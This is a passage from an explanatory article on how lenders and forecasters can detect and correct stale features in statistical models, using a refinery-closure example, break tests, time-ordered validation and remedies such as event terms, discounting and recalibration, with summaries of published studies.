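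Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024), in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, designed a test that comes closer. They gave seven models passages from Japanese companies' financial results and asked for a score from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), once with the company's name in the prompt and once without. The difference between the scores measures the effect of the name. A company's past could contribute to that effect, but so could its size, industry or current reputation.

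To isolate the effect of an old scandal, researchers could apply the method of Nakagawa and colleagues to companies that had a scandal years ago and to similar companies that did not. They would also need to know how both groups performed afterwards, because a lower score for the companies with a scandal would be correct if those companies remained riskier.

Comparing models with yearly cutoffs could then show whether the effect fades as newer text accumulates. Their training text includes old pages, which are a drawback for other purposes but would be useful here, because a model with a 2024 cutoff could still have learned from reports of a 2014 scandal.

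## How can a stale feature be found before it drives decisions?

To find a stale feature, a lender has to compare what the feature implied during the event with what it implies now. The standard accuracy test and most monitoring software don't make that comparison, so a lender that relies on them will probably not notice the problem. Several other checks do, but each misses some cases, so it makes sense to run more than one.

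### Why routine checks miss it

The usual accuracy test measures a model's errors on a random sample of records kept out of training. In the refinery example, both that sample and the training data would include the closure. Leaving noise aside, the average squared error on the sample would be 8.3 for a model that ignores fuel price and 2.5 for the line with a slope of 1.39, so the test would strongly favour using fuel price. In month 37, though, the line's error would be 1.9 and the other model's would be zero.

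Many organisations also run software that compares recent inputs with older ones, without using outcomes, and raises an alarm when they differ. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) explains that such software can detect a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), whether or not the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(Y | X), changes too, but it can't detect a change in P(Y | X) alone. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) says these monitors rely on the assumption that the two often change together.

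They did change together in the lender's data, because price differences shrank when the refinery reopened. But if people had got their jobs back in month 4 while a damaged pipeline kept fuel prices uneven until month 7, the monitor would have raised no alarm when the link ended in month 4 and a false alarm in month 7. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) notes that these monitors often raise false alarms because they react to any change in the inputs, and that staff waste effort checking whether each change matters.

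A "data drift" monitor may not look for stale features, because the term sometimes means only a change in the inputs (*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, 2023).

Engineers also call values stale when a data feed freezes and keeps repeating an old value, but that is a different fault. With a frozen feed, the model might receive last month's fuel price, whereas a stale feature is an up-to-date price that no longer indicates risk. In *How to spot outliers*, Peysakhovich and Sieradzki (2026) inserted eight kinds of error, including frozen values, into daily risk figures for 183 credit-derivative trades at the bank UBS. All six of their statistical detectors missed every frozen value, because a repeated value looks as normal as it did the day before. A simple rule for repeated values caught them all, which isn't surprising because it was designed for exactly this error. The rule wouldn't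 help with the lender's fuel prices, which kept changing normally.

### Testing on later data

A *time-ordered split* trains the model on earlier data and tests it only on later data. If the lender trains on months 1 to 24 and tests on months 25 to 36, the slope is 1.56 and the test period contains no closure rows. Including fuel price raises the average squared error in the test months by 2.4, so the model predicts better without it.

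Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024), in *TabReD*, found that the split can also change which type of model looks best. They assembled eight dated industrial data sets on subjects such as loan defaults, insurance and delivery times, and compared three time-ordered splits with three random splits of the same size. With time-ordered splits, scores were worse overall and generally varied more between runs. The ranking of the models changed, and XGBoost's lead over simple neural networks shrank on six of the eight data sets. One possible reason is that XGBoost had been using clues to the date, which help only when the training and test sets come from the same period.

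Xu and colleagues likewise warn that a random split can let a model use information from the future during training, which inflates its score. But many public data sets lack the timestamps needed for a time-ordered test. Rubachev and colleagues identified 53 data sets in earlier benchmarks that might have drifted over time, and only 15 had timestamps.

A random split is still the right test for some purposes. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark paper, gives the example of two people working with the same bank transactions. One looks for fraud in past transactions. A random split suits this task because the records to be checked come from the same period as the training data. The other wants to stop fraud in new transactions and so needs a test on later data.

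A time-ordered test can find a stale feature only if the link ended before the test period did. If the refinery had closed in months 31 to 36 and the lender had tested on months 34 to 36, both the training data and the test data would have included the closure, and fuel price would have looked like an excellent feature. Using several split dates makes the result less dependent on one period. *Beyond IID* does this by moving the split date back repeatedly, always keeping at least half the data for training. But no split date can reveal a link that ends after the last outcome in the file.

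Noise can also hide the problem. Suppose the lender has 20 districts, and their late-payment rates vary around the true line with a standard deviation of 10 units. The noise then contributes 100 to the squared error, compared with 2.4 from fuel price. Over the 12 test months, the difference in error between the models with and without fuel price would typically be 1.2 standard errors from zero, so it could easily be due to chance.

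The lender can learn more from the same months by estimating their fuel-price slope and comparing it with the model's slope of 1.56. The gap would typically be 2.4 standard errors, twice as large as the gap in overall accuracy. Comparing overall accuracy is therefore a rather insensitive way to check a single feature.

### Testing a model and choosing its settings

Before the final test, a lender usually has to choose settings such as the strength of a shrinkage penalty or the number of training steps. It does this by comparing versions of the model on a *validation set*, which is separate from the training and test sets. One option is to order all three sets by date, with the oldest records for training, newer ones for validation and the newest for the test.

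Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that this ordering gives worse models. They tested 11 types of model on the eight *TabReD* data sets, always using later data for the final test. When they divided the earlier records between training and validation at random instead of by date, performance on the final test improved by an average of 2.17%. The spread between runs also rose by an average of 154%, though for some models it hardly changed.

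The usual ordering is a problem partly because it reserves the most recent records for validation, so the model trains only on older ones. In an experiment with three types of model, training on more recent data, with the same validation and test sets, improved performance by an average of 1.62%. The validation set can also be misleading if it is much closer in time to the training data than the test set is. Reducing that mismatch improved performance by another 0.59%.

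Cai and Ye therefore propose training on the most recent records and validating on older ones. This improved performance by 2.18%, about as much as the random split did, but the spread between runs rose by only 17%. The method assumes that the data change at a similar rate throughout the record, which isn't true when there is a sudden event. If the lender validated on its oldest months, it would choose the settings that best predicted late payments while the refinery was closed.

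These results are compatible with those of Rubachev and colleagues. A test on later data estimates how well a model will do in future, while the choice of training and validation data affects how good the model is. In *TabReD*, the random splits shuffled the training, validation and test sets together, which made the test easier and gave the models more recent training data. Some of the change in ranking could therefore come from the training data. For example, models that predict by looking up similar past records did poorly in *TabReD*, but were among those that gained most when Cai and Ye trained them on more recent records.

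*Beyond IID* instead divides the earlier data into blocks of time and validates on each in turn, so the latest records also contribute to training. Across data sets with a time or group structure, this gave better results on average than random blocks, while the models' ranking stayed much the same. According to the paper, the best way to validate such models is still an open question. The lender could reasonably choose settings using blocks of months, keep a later period for the final test, and then train the model it will use on records up to the present.

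### Comparing fits from different periods

To find out which feature has changed, the lender can fit the same model separately to each period and organise the results in a grid that shows how well each period's model predicts every other period. Holzinger and Colletti used a similar grid of training cutoffs and test periods, and kept 30% of each period's records out of training so they could also test the models fairly on past periods.

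In the lender's grid of 12 quarters, models trained on each of the last 11 quarters would predict the others in that group well but the first quarter badly. The model trained on the first quarter would do badly on all the others. That pattern suggests a temporary event. If the link had weakened gradually instead, errors would be larger the further apart two quarters were.

To compare a single coefficient between two periods, the lender needs its estimates, b₁ and b₂, and their standard errors, s₁ and s₂. A standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance. If the two samples are independent, then

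z = (b₂ − b₁) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

and a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur by chance about 5% of the time if the true coefficients were equal.

Montana and colleagues published the figures for such a comparison in their study of two generations in Chicago. They fitted the same logistic regression to each cohort, with six features and ten coefficients because some features, such as marital status, had several categories. The coefficient for having a first-generation immigrant caregiver changed from −0.498 in the older cohort to 0.453 in the younger one, with standard errors of 0.153 and 0.231. The difference is 0.951 with a standard error of 0.277, so z is 3.43.

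| Feature | Older cohort (standard error) | Younger cohort (standard error) | z | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.651 (0.092) | 0.615 (0.152) | −0.20 | 0.841 |
| Black | 0.210 (0.133) | 0.315 (0.197) | 0.44 | 0.658 |
| Latino | 0.427 (0.158) | −0.061 (0.224) | −1.78 | 0.075 |
| Caregiver a second-generation immigrant | −0.679 (0.149) | −0.329 (0.234) | 1.26 | 0.206 |
| Caregiver a first-generation immigrant | −0.498 (0.153) | 0.453 (0.231) | 3.43 | 0.001 |
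| Family poverty | 0.209 (0.092) | −0.112 (0.154) | −1.79 | 0.074 |
| Caregiver divorced, separated or widowed | −0.097 (0.100) | 0.453 (0.149) | 3.06 | 0.002 |
| Caregiver cohabiting | 0.184 (0.089) | 0.164 (0.117) | −0.14 | 0.890 |
| Caregiver single | 0.162 (0.100) | 0.675 (0.160) | 2.72 | 0.007 |
| Low self-control | 0.300 (0.090) | 0.325 (0.143) | 0.15 | 0.881 |

Three of the ten changes have p-values below 0.01, but testing more coefficients makes it more likely that at least one will seem to change by chance. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.005. The p-values for first-generation immigrant caregivers and for divorced, separated or widowed caregivers are below this threshold, but the p-value for single caregivers, 0.007, is not.

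Of the two features, only having a first-generation immigrant caregiver looks stale. It was clearly associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older cohort, so a model trained on that cohort would wrongly lower the predicted risk for the younger one. Having a divorced, separated or widowed caregiver had no clear link with arrest in the older cohort but was associated with a higher risk in the younger one, so the older model missed a new sign of risk.

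The table gives only weak evidence that the coefficient for family poverty changed between cohorts (p = 0.074). The coefficient was statistically significant in the older cohort but not in the younger one, which doesn't show that the link disappeared. The test would probably have missed the change even if it had. If the true coefficient had fallen from 0.209 to zero, a test with these standard errors would have detected the fall only about one time in five at the 5% level, and less often with the Bonferroni threshold.

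Montana and colleagues also warn that which coefficients shift depends on which features the model includes. This is common when features are correlated. Their table is therefore better evidence that the model as a whole had changed than that any particular feature had.

The feature's units can also change in meaning. Cai and Ye (2025) distinguish a feature's absolute value from its place in the current distribution in *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*. For example, a salary that once counted as high may become ordinary as other people's pay rises. If risk depends on relative income and everyone's income doubles, the coefficient per dollar halves, which can make the feature look stale even though relative income has the same effect. Measuring income in standard deviations for each period avoids this false alarm. But if risk depends on the absolute amount,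 this scaling can cause a false alarm when the spread changes, so it's safer to try both scales. The lender's fuel-price slope fell to zero on both.

Tree models and neural networks don't have one coefficient per feature, but a lender can still compare how strongly each feature is associated with the outcome in different periods. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of check before deployment. The study used gene activity to predict a score for how cells responded to a gene-editing experiment. The associations between gene activity and the score were similar in two human cell lines but changed sharply between day 2 and day 7. The predictions followed the same pattern. Those from a ridge regression had a rank correlation with the score of 0.442 on the cells and day it was trained on, 0.399 when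 it was trained on the other cell line, and 0.008 on the later day.

This example may make the check look more reliable than it is. The score was calculated by subtracting day 2 measurements from day 7 measurements, so a high reading on day 2 would tend to go with a lower score, and a high reading on day 7 with a higher one. The associations could therefore have changed partly because of the subtraction, whatever happened in the cells.

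### Searching for a break

Comparing periods requires a date to divide them. When the lender knows the date, it can use a test that Gregory Chow published in 1960. The test fits one model to all the data, then separate models before and after the date, and measures how much the separate models reduce the squared error:

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

Here S is the sum of squared errors for the single model, S₁ and S₂ are the sums for the separate models, k is the number of coefficients in each model and n is the number of rows. With 20 districts and the same noise as before, a break at the end of month 3 would give the lender an F of roughly 18, compared with the usual 5% threshold of about 3.9. With one coefficient, F is essentially the square of z.

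That threshold is too low if the lender chose the date by looking at the data, as Perron's critics argued about the 1929 crash. Donald Andrews's 1993 test covers every date in the middle of the record, usually leaving out 15% at each end, and uses a higher threshold to allow for the search. For one coefficient, the threshold is nearly 9. In a 36-month record, the earliest date tested would be the end of month 6. F would be roughly 16 there, so the test would still detect a break, but it would date the end of the closure three months late.

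A test for one break can miss a temporary event in the middle of a record, because the periods before and after the event are alike. If the refinery had closed in months 16 to 18, the best single break would give an F of only about 8. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's 1998 method can find several breaks, but it requires a minimum length for each segment. Any minimum longer than three months would force the lender to combine closure rows with quiet ones.

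*CUSUM* tests, which Robert Brown, James Durbin and J. M. Evans described in 1975, are useful for continuous monitoring. They predict each new outcome from the earlier data and keep a running total of the errors. If the model is still right, positive and negative errors roughly cancel, but if its predictions are consistently too high, the total moves steadily in one direction. Such a test could have detected the overprediction of arrests in Chicago.

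A total of the prediction errors would not detect the lender's stale feature. The old line predicts too many late payments where fuel is expensive and too few where it is cheap, so the errors cancel within each month. The lender could fix this by multiplying each error by the difference between the district's fuel price and the average before adding it to the total. The products would then tend to have the same sign and would not cancel.

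All these tests are best used for screening. In a very large data set, a break can be statistically significant but too small to matter. The basic versions also assume that the errors in different rows are independent. A district that pays unusually late one month will often do so the next, so 20 districts over 36 months provide less information than 720 independent rows. Unless the lender adjusts for this, the tests will produce too many false alarms.

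### Training again without the event

An *event-deletion refit* shows how much one event affects a model's predictions. The lender retrains the model without the event window and compares the new and old predictions. Without months 1 to 3, the fuel-price slope falls from 1.39 to 0. For a district where fuel costs 3 units more than average, the prediction falls from 4.17 to 0.

Removing any three months will change a model somewhat, so the lender should also try removing three quiet months for comparison. This raises the slope only slightly, from 1.39 to 1.43. The closure therefore affects the slope far more than an ordinary quarter does. With a neural network, the lender should also repeat each fit several times, because results vary between runs. Each run should start from random weights, since a network that starts from the old weights could still reflect the deleted rows.

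The refit can't show which model predicts better. If the closure had left households in debt, the original model might be the more accurate one. The lender has to test both models on outcomes from after the event.

The refit can also leave traces of the event in the data. A borrower who missed a payment during the closure will still have an "ever missed a payment" flag in month 20, so the lender would have to recalculate the flag from the remaining history as well as delete the closure's rows. The refit also depends on having the right dates for the closure. If the lender deleted only months 2 and 3, the remaining closure month would still give fuel price a slope of 0.86.

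Setting the dates is harder when several things change at about the same time. For example, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found in monthly US unemployment insurance records that unemployment risk had started to rise in early 2022 in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks. Many people link the worsening job prospects in these occupations to the launch of ChatGPT, which came in November 2022, eight months after US interest rates began to rise.

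The launch appeared to have a large effect when Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their model. Once they allowed interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently from others, the effect of the launch was no longer statistically significant, and including the launch added less than 0.001 to R², the share of variation the model explains. An analyst who attributed everything after November 2022 to AI could therefore be measuring mostly the effect of interest rates.

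This analysis can't completely separate the two, because rates stayed high for much of the period after the launch. But the launch can't explain a rise that began months earlier. A refit has the same limitation. If the lender had also relaxed its lending rules during the refinery closure, deleting those months would remove both effects without showing which mattered.

### Predicting the date and tracking the weights

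A lender that doesn't know which event to look for can find candidates by training a classifier to predict which period each row came from, much as Hendel did with loan and hospital records. If the classifier succeeds, the inputs differ between periods, and the features it relies on most are worth checking. In the lender's data, the size of the price difference alone would separate closure rows from quiet rows with an AUC of 0.87.

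Some classifiers would miss the change in prices. Both unusually high and unusually low prices were more common during the closure, so a logistic regression on the price itself would score about 0.5, no better than guessing, but a tree could use both extremes. Even a classifier that found every difference would show only that the inputs had changed. The same inputs can imply a different risk, so a score of 0.5 wouldn't rule out a stale feature.

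Another method, from *Learning Causal Models Online* (Javed, White and Bengio, 2020), updates a linear model as outcomes arrive and tracks how much each feature's weight varies. A weight should settle if the feature's relationship to the outcome stays the same, and will keep moving if that relationship keeps changing. The method gradually reduces the influence of features whose weights vary more than average.

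They tested it on a task where the model had to tell whether a handwritten digit was between 0 and 4 or between 5 and 9. They made a quarter of the answers wrong at random, so the digit itself could predict the answer only 75% of the time. Each digit also had a colour, which predicted the answer 80% of the time in some parts of the training data and 90% in others. In the final test, the colour predicted the answer only 10% of the time.

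An ordinary model updated in the same way relied on colour and was right 85% of the time in training but only 10% in the final test. Javed and colleagues' model learned to ignore colour and was right 75% of the time in both. When they shuffled the training data, they could no longer identify colour as the problem from the variation in the weights, because the evidence depended on the order of the records.

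The method can't detect a link that changes only after training. In a version of the task with images, colour stayed 85% reliable throughout training. The model used colour and scored 84% in training but only 14% in the final test.

The main experiment also gave the method far more evidence than most lenders would have. The reliability of colour switched about once every 10,000 examples, or roughly 100 times in a million, while the lender's fuel-price link changed only once. If a feature was useful during one crisis and then stopped working, its weight might not vary enough to stand out from weights that are merely noisy.

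### Short periods and late outcomes

Stale features are hardest to find soon after the link has ended. Suppose the refinery was closed for the first 33 months and reopened in month 34. At the end of month 36, the lender's fitted slope would still be 1.99, close to the slope of 2 during the closure. With 20 districts and the same noise as before, comparing the three new months with the previous 33 would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting the change. The lender would need about ten months of data after the reopening to have an 80% chance.

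An old, short event is easier to deal with. The wide spread of fuel prices in months 1 to 3 gave the closure a large influence on the fitted line, but it made the closure's slope easy to measure. If prices had varied no more than usual, a comparison would have had only about a one-in-three chance of finding the change in slope. But the closure would also have done little harm, because the fitted slope would have been 0.17.

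There is no clear size below which a change can't be detected. Choi, Shook and Dubrawski (2026) tested this in *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models*, using simulated series of 128 values, some of which contained a change in average, variance or trend. As the changes got smaller, the classifiers' accuracy fell gradually, and it fell faster for a classifier that used only summary statistics than for one that used features from Chronos2, a large pretrained model. A test that finds no change is therefore weak evidence of stability unless the lender also works out how large a change the test could have detected.

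Late outcomes add to the delay. *STUDD* (2021) notes that most methods for detecting concept drift track a model's performance and assume that outcomes are available soon after each prediction, but that outcomes may come too late or never. If a payment counts as late only after 90 days, the lender's delay grows from ten months to thirteen. The Allegheny tool's predictions cover two years, so after any change the county would have to wait at least that long for a complete set of outcomes.

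Meanwhile, the lender could track an earlier sign of trouble, such as a borrower's first missed payment. This gives a faster warning, but the link between a missed payment and a serious default can also change. The lender could also closely follow a small random sample of loans instead of waiting for complete records on all of them. None of these checks can show whether the model still overestimates the risk of borrowers the lender refuses.

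## How can a model be corrected without discarding its history?

A lender can remove the outdated link between fuel prices and risk by deleting the rows from the refinery closure and refitting the model. But those rows also contain information about features that still predict risk, such as household debt. If the lender knows when the closure happened, it can keep the rows and fit a separate fuel-price slope for those months.

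### A separate slope for the event

Let x be a district's fuel price and y its late-payment rate, both relative to the month's average as before. Let E be 1 in months 1 to 3 and 0 in every other month. The lender fits

y = b·x + d·E·x

In a quiet month the second term is zero and the slope is b. During the closure the slope is b + d. Least squares can now fit each period separately, giving a slope of 0 in quiet months and 2 during the closure, so b is 0 and d is 2. In month 37 E is 0, and the model correctly gives fuel price no weight.

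The event term has to include the feature. Adding E alone would only let the average late-payment rate differ during the closure, but in these data that average is already zero in every month, so the slope would stay at 1.39.

The model still estimates the slope for household debt from all 36 months. The lender also keeps an estimate of a closure's effect, and could set E to 1 if the refinery closed again. Like deletion, the method needs the right dates. It also assumes that the closure didn't change the slopes of the other features.

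A shrinkage penalty can undo part of the correction. With the penalty used earlier (λ = 36) on both b and d, the best fit is b = 0.52 and d = 1.00. The penalty is larger for one large coefficient than for two moderate ones, so some of the closure's slope moves back into b. If the lender penalises only b, b returns to 0.

A tree model or neural network can take E as an extra input, with E set to 0 for new loans. This lets the model learn a different link for the closure but doesn't force it to. The lender should check what the model predicts for districts where fuel is expensive when E is 0.

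### What forecasters did with the pandemic months

Prophet, a free forecasting program from Facebook, can treat an event as a one-off. Its documentation page *Handling Shocks* illustrates this with daily pedestrian counts at one spot in central Melbourne. With default settings, the program treated the falls during lockdowns and the rebounds after them as part of the long-term trend. It therefore allowed for similar jumps in the future and forecast a very strong recovery in 2022.

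The example then treats Melbourne's four lockdowns as holidays that never recur. The program assigned a large negative effect to those days, and the forecast trend became more moderate. Another version fits one weekly pattern before 21 March 2020 and another from that date on. The busiest day moved from Friday to Saturday, perhaps because people who worked from home went out less on Friday nights. The forecast uses the later pattern, so the analyst has to decide that this change will last and the lockdowns will not. The example explains the method but doesn't test it, because it doesn't compare any of these forecasts with later pedestrian counts.

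Economists faced a similar choice with *vector autoregressions* (VARs), which forecast several series together from all their past values. Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, published monthly forecasts of the US economy from April 2020 to August 2021. Their VAR covered eleven series, including output, unemployment and prices, with data starting in 1964. They estimated its coefficients only from data up to January 2020, but started each forecast from the latest figures.

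Leaving out the extreme months made a large difference at first. In May 2020, the model estimated with those months predicted that output would fall more than 40% below its December 2019 level by the end of the year. Without them, it predicted a fall of about 20%. This was still far too pessimistic, because output returned to its old level within the forecast period. Deleting rows from the training data can't correct that kind of error, because the model had learned from earlier recessions that shocks last and applied that pattern to the huge shock in the latest figures.

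Schorfheide and Song recommend dropping March to June 2020 from the data and keeping the later months. From July 2020, their forecasts were about as accurate as the median of a survey of professional forecasters. They had only six quarterly surveys for comparison and judged the forecasts from graphs, so the evidence is encouraging but imprecise.

Another approach keeps every month but allows for larger shocks. Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, multiply the usual size of a shock by a factor s, which is 1 before the pandemic and has a separate value for each of the pandemic's first three months. Fitting this model amounts to dividing each month's data by s, so each month's weight is proportional to 1/s². The estimates of s were about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May, which gave April 2020 about 1/4,900 of its normal weight.

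The resulting coefficients implied nearly the same responses to shocks as a model estimated without those months. When Lenza and Primiceri included the months at full weight, the responses became explosive. They therefore accept deleting the months to estimate coefficients, but not to forecast, because deletion "vastly underestimates uncertainty". If a forecaster deletes the only months with enormous shocks, the model's forecasts will be based on shocks of ordinary size. The journal version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), says more cautiously that deletion "may underestimate uncertainty".

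It is hard to know how quickly the shocks will shrink. In August 2020, Lenza and Primiceri had no data on this, so they assumed that the excess would fall by about 20% a month. On that assumption, s would start at 20 in May and still be about 5 in December. With another year of data, Schorfheide and Song found that this method gave central forecasts similar to their own but unreasonably wide ranges. Their own ranges were sometimes too narrow. For example, unemployment fell faster than the 90% range of their July 2020 forecast allowed. The two studies agree about the coefficients but don't settle how much uncertainty the forecasts should include.

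A third approach uses event terms. *Pandemic Priors* (Cascaldi-Garcia, 2022) gave each of eight US series a separate constant for each month from March to August 2020, about 1% of a sample that began in 1975. The ranges of plausible values for the persistence of consumption, estimated with and without these constants, hardly overlapped. In forecasts made in March 2022, the ordinary model had unemployment rising almost at once, while the model with event terms had it falling for about eight months first. The event terms hardly changed the results for share prices, consumer prices and a measure of credit risk.

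The study also tested the method on simulated data, where the true coefficients were known. After very large shocks, the ranges from the model with event terms contained the true values, while those from the ordinary model sometimes didn't.

A simple constant works here because a national series has only one value per month. A constant for April 2020 can fit that value exactly, which leaves nothing for the other coefficients to explain. This is nearly the same as deleting April as an outcome, though April's figures still help to predict May. A constant would fail for the lender because it can't absorb the differences between the many districts in each month.

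Allowing for larger shocks wouldn't help the lender much either. With the same noise as in the earlier tests, the closure's rows fit a common slope only slightly worse than the quiet rows do, so the estimate of s would be about 1.04 and the fuel-price slope would fall only from 1.39 to 1.35. The method is designed for months when the shocks are enormous but the usual relationships hold, whereas in the lender's data the relationship changed.

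### Discounting and windows

Discounting and windows don't require the date of an event. *Discounting* gives older rows less weight. With a half-life of 12 months, a row of age *a* months has a weight of 0.5^(*a*/12). If month 36 has age 0, the three closure months are 33 to 35 months old. Their weights add up to 0.42, and those of the 33 quiet months add up to 15.17.

The variance of fuel prices still matters, and it was 25 times as large during the closure. The closure's influence is therefore 25 × 0.42 = 10.5, compared with 15.2 for the quiet months, so

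slope = 2 × 10.5 / (10.5 + 15.2) = 0.82.

Discounting also makes the estimates noisier, because it puts most of the weight on the newest rows. The usual measure of this effect is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each month. Here Σw is 15.59 and Σw² is 9.02, so the 36 months are equivalent to about 27 equally weighted ones. A half-life of 4.4 months would lower the slope to 0.10, but it would also reduce the effective sample to 13 months.

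A 24-month window keeps only months 13 to 36, when the slope was 0 throughout. It removes all three months of the closure but also discards nine quiet months, so the lender loses a third of its data.

The table shows how each remedy affects both the stale feature and household debt, which has the same variance every month and is uncorrelated with fuel price.

| Remedy | Fuel-price slope | Effective months of data on debt | Increase in debt's margin of error |
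|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 36 | – |
| Separate slope for the closure | 0 | 36 | 0% |
| Deleting months 1 to 3 | 0 | 33 | 4% |
| Discounting, 12-month half-life | 0.82 | 27 | 16% |
| Discounting, 4.4-month half-life | 0.10 | 13 | 69% |
| 24-month window | 0 | 24 | 22% |

A separate slope is the best remedy here, provided the lender knows the dates and only the fuel-price link changed. If the slope for debt had also drifted over the three years, the window could do better than it does in the table.

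The window's result also depends on when the lender fits the model. At the end of month 24, the window would have contained all three closure months, and the slope would have been 1.56. The slope would then have fallen to 1.39, 1.04 and 0 over the next three months as the closure months left the window. The ghost effect causes the same kind of sudden change in value at risk.

Tests on real data show how costly a very short window can be. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, trained three popular tree-based methods either on all earlier periods or on the latest period alone, then tested them on later periods. On ten real data sets, the average AUC with the latest period alone was lower for all three:

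| Method | All earlier periods | Latest period only |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.794 | 0.752 |
| XGBoost | 0.795 | 0.769 |
| LightGBM | 0.778 | 0.706 |

On eight artificial data sets, which changed more over time on average, the order reversed. CatBoost's AUC was 0.613 with all periods and 0.684 with only the latest one. These data sets are small, so the latest period may have had very few rows to learn from. A lender with thousands of recent loans would lose less by training only on those.

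There is less evidence for discounting. Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, tested it as part of a larger system for weighting training data. They divided 178 wine records into five artificial time periods and made labels more likely to be wrong the older they were. The table gives the error rates of their main method.

| Rate at which labels went out of date | Error without discounting | Error with discounting |
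|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| 0.1 | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| 0.2 | 10.1% | 10.6% |
| 0.3 | 14.4% | 12.6% |
| 0.4 | 19.8% | 20.2% |

Discounting helped at only one of the five rates, 0.3, and hurt slightly at 0.2 and 0.4. Zahn and colleagues see a clear benefit at moderate drift, but there is no obvious reason for this pattern, and with so few records the improvement could be chance. The discount was also mild, since a record one period older had about 10% less weight.

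When the researchers shifted the inputs of older records and left the labels correct, discounting raised the error by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points. As with covariate shift, such records can still be useful, so giving them less weight may discard information. This experiment adds only a little support for that argument.

### Methods that look for stable relationships

Some methods are designed to identify lasting relationships without anyone having to choose an event or a half-life. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation, which searches for a representation of the data for which the same predictor is best in every environment. If the lender treated the closure and the quiet months as two environments, such a method should reject fuel price, whose slope was 2 in one and 0 in the other, and keep household debt if its slope was the same in both.

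Like the method of Javed and colleagues, this works only if the link changed within the training data. The lender also has to divide the data into environments with different shares of closure months.

In several comparisons summarised by Helli and colleagues, these methods often did no better than ordinary training. Wild-Time tested 13 methods on five data sets that change over time, and none consistently did better than ordinary training. TableShift compared 19 types of model on 15 tasks with tabular data (data in rows and columns). Methods designed for changing data did not consistently outperform standard tree-based models, and where they lost less accuracy on new data, they also did worse on data like the training set. Results were similar on two other benchmarks, WhyShift and Wild-Tab.

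Stable relationships may still be useful despite these results. A method may fail because the training environments differ from the future in other ways, or because there are too few of them to identify which relationships are stable. But a lender shouldn't assume that a method has removed a stale feature just because the method is described as stable.

Helli and colleagues adapted TabPFN, a neural network that takes a whole training set as input and predicts new cases in one step, without fitting a separate model. TabPFN learns to do this beforehand from millions of artificial data sets. Helli and colleagues trained their version on artificial data sets in which some causal links changed over time, so that it could learn to recognise such changes and project them forward.

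| Test data | Measure | Best existing method | Drift-Resilient TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight artificial data sets | AUC | 0.749 | 0.844 |
| Eight artificial data sets | Accuracy | 0.665 | 0.754 |
| Ten real data sets | AUC | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Ten real data sets | Accuracy | 0.712 | 0.736 |

The large gains were on artificial data, which resemble the network's training data. On real data, the improvement in AUC was well within the margin of error. Accuracy rose more, and the predicted probabilities were closer to the actual rates, with an average error of 0.062 instead of 0.083. The method therefore seems to help more with estimating the level of risk than with ranking. It also learned from links that change over time in a pattern it can extrapolate, which an abrupt closure that ends for good may not have.

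*TIFO* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates each stretch of time-series data into waves of different frequencies. It scores each frequency by dividing its average strength across the training data by the standard deviation of that strength. A daily cycle with an average strength of 10 scores 10 if the standard deviation is 1, but 2 if it is 5. A small network turns the scores into weights, which strengthen or weaken each frequency before an ordinary forecasting model receives the data.

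This method gave the best result in 18 of 28 forecasting tests against existing ways to normalise a series, and the second-best in six. On one data set, it reduced the average squared error of two forecasting models by 33% and 55%. Such methods can therefore work well when a series has strong regular cycles. But the lender's fuel-price link was not a cycle, so a method that filters frequencies has no direct way to find it.

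### Adjusting the baseline or refitting the weights

If everyone's risk has fallen by the same proportion, the old model still ranks people correctly. The lender can correct the model's predictions by multiplying them all by one number, without changing any feature's weight. For a model with a calibration slope of 0.53, like the six-feature model in Chicago, that number is 0.53.

*Recalibration* leaves the old model as it is and adjusts its output. When the output is a probability, analysts usually adjust its log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. They add a constant to correct the average level, and may also multiply by a second number to spread the predictions out or pull them closer together. Recalibration needs much less new data than a full refit because it estimates only one or two numbers.

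Recalibration can't repair a stale feature in a model that also has valid ones. Suppose household debt has a true slope of 1, so the old model predicts 1.39 × fuel price + 1 × debt. In the quiet months only debt matters. If the lender regresses recent outcomes on the old predictions, the best multiplier is 1/(1.39² + 1), or 0.34. The recalibrated model then has a slope of 0.47 for fuel price, which should be 0, and 0.34 for debt, which should be 1. Districts also stay in the same order, because the lender has multiplied every prediction by the same positive number.

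The lender can fix this by adding fuel price to the recalibration as a separate feature. The best fit to the quiet months is then 1 × the old prediction − 1.39 × fuel price, which cancels the stale link and restores debt's slope to 1. The lender fits only two coefficients, even if the model has a dozen other features whose weights are still correct. Two clinical studies in the review by Guo and colleagues used this kind of partial update.

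To decide how much of the model to change, the lender can recalibrate it first and then check whether the remaining errors are related to any feature. If they aren't, adjusting the baseline is probably enough. If they are related to one or two features, a partial update may be enough. If many of the links between features and outcomes have changed, the lender should refit the whole model, provided it has enough recent outcomes.

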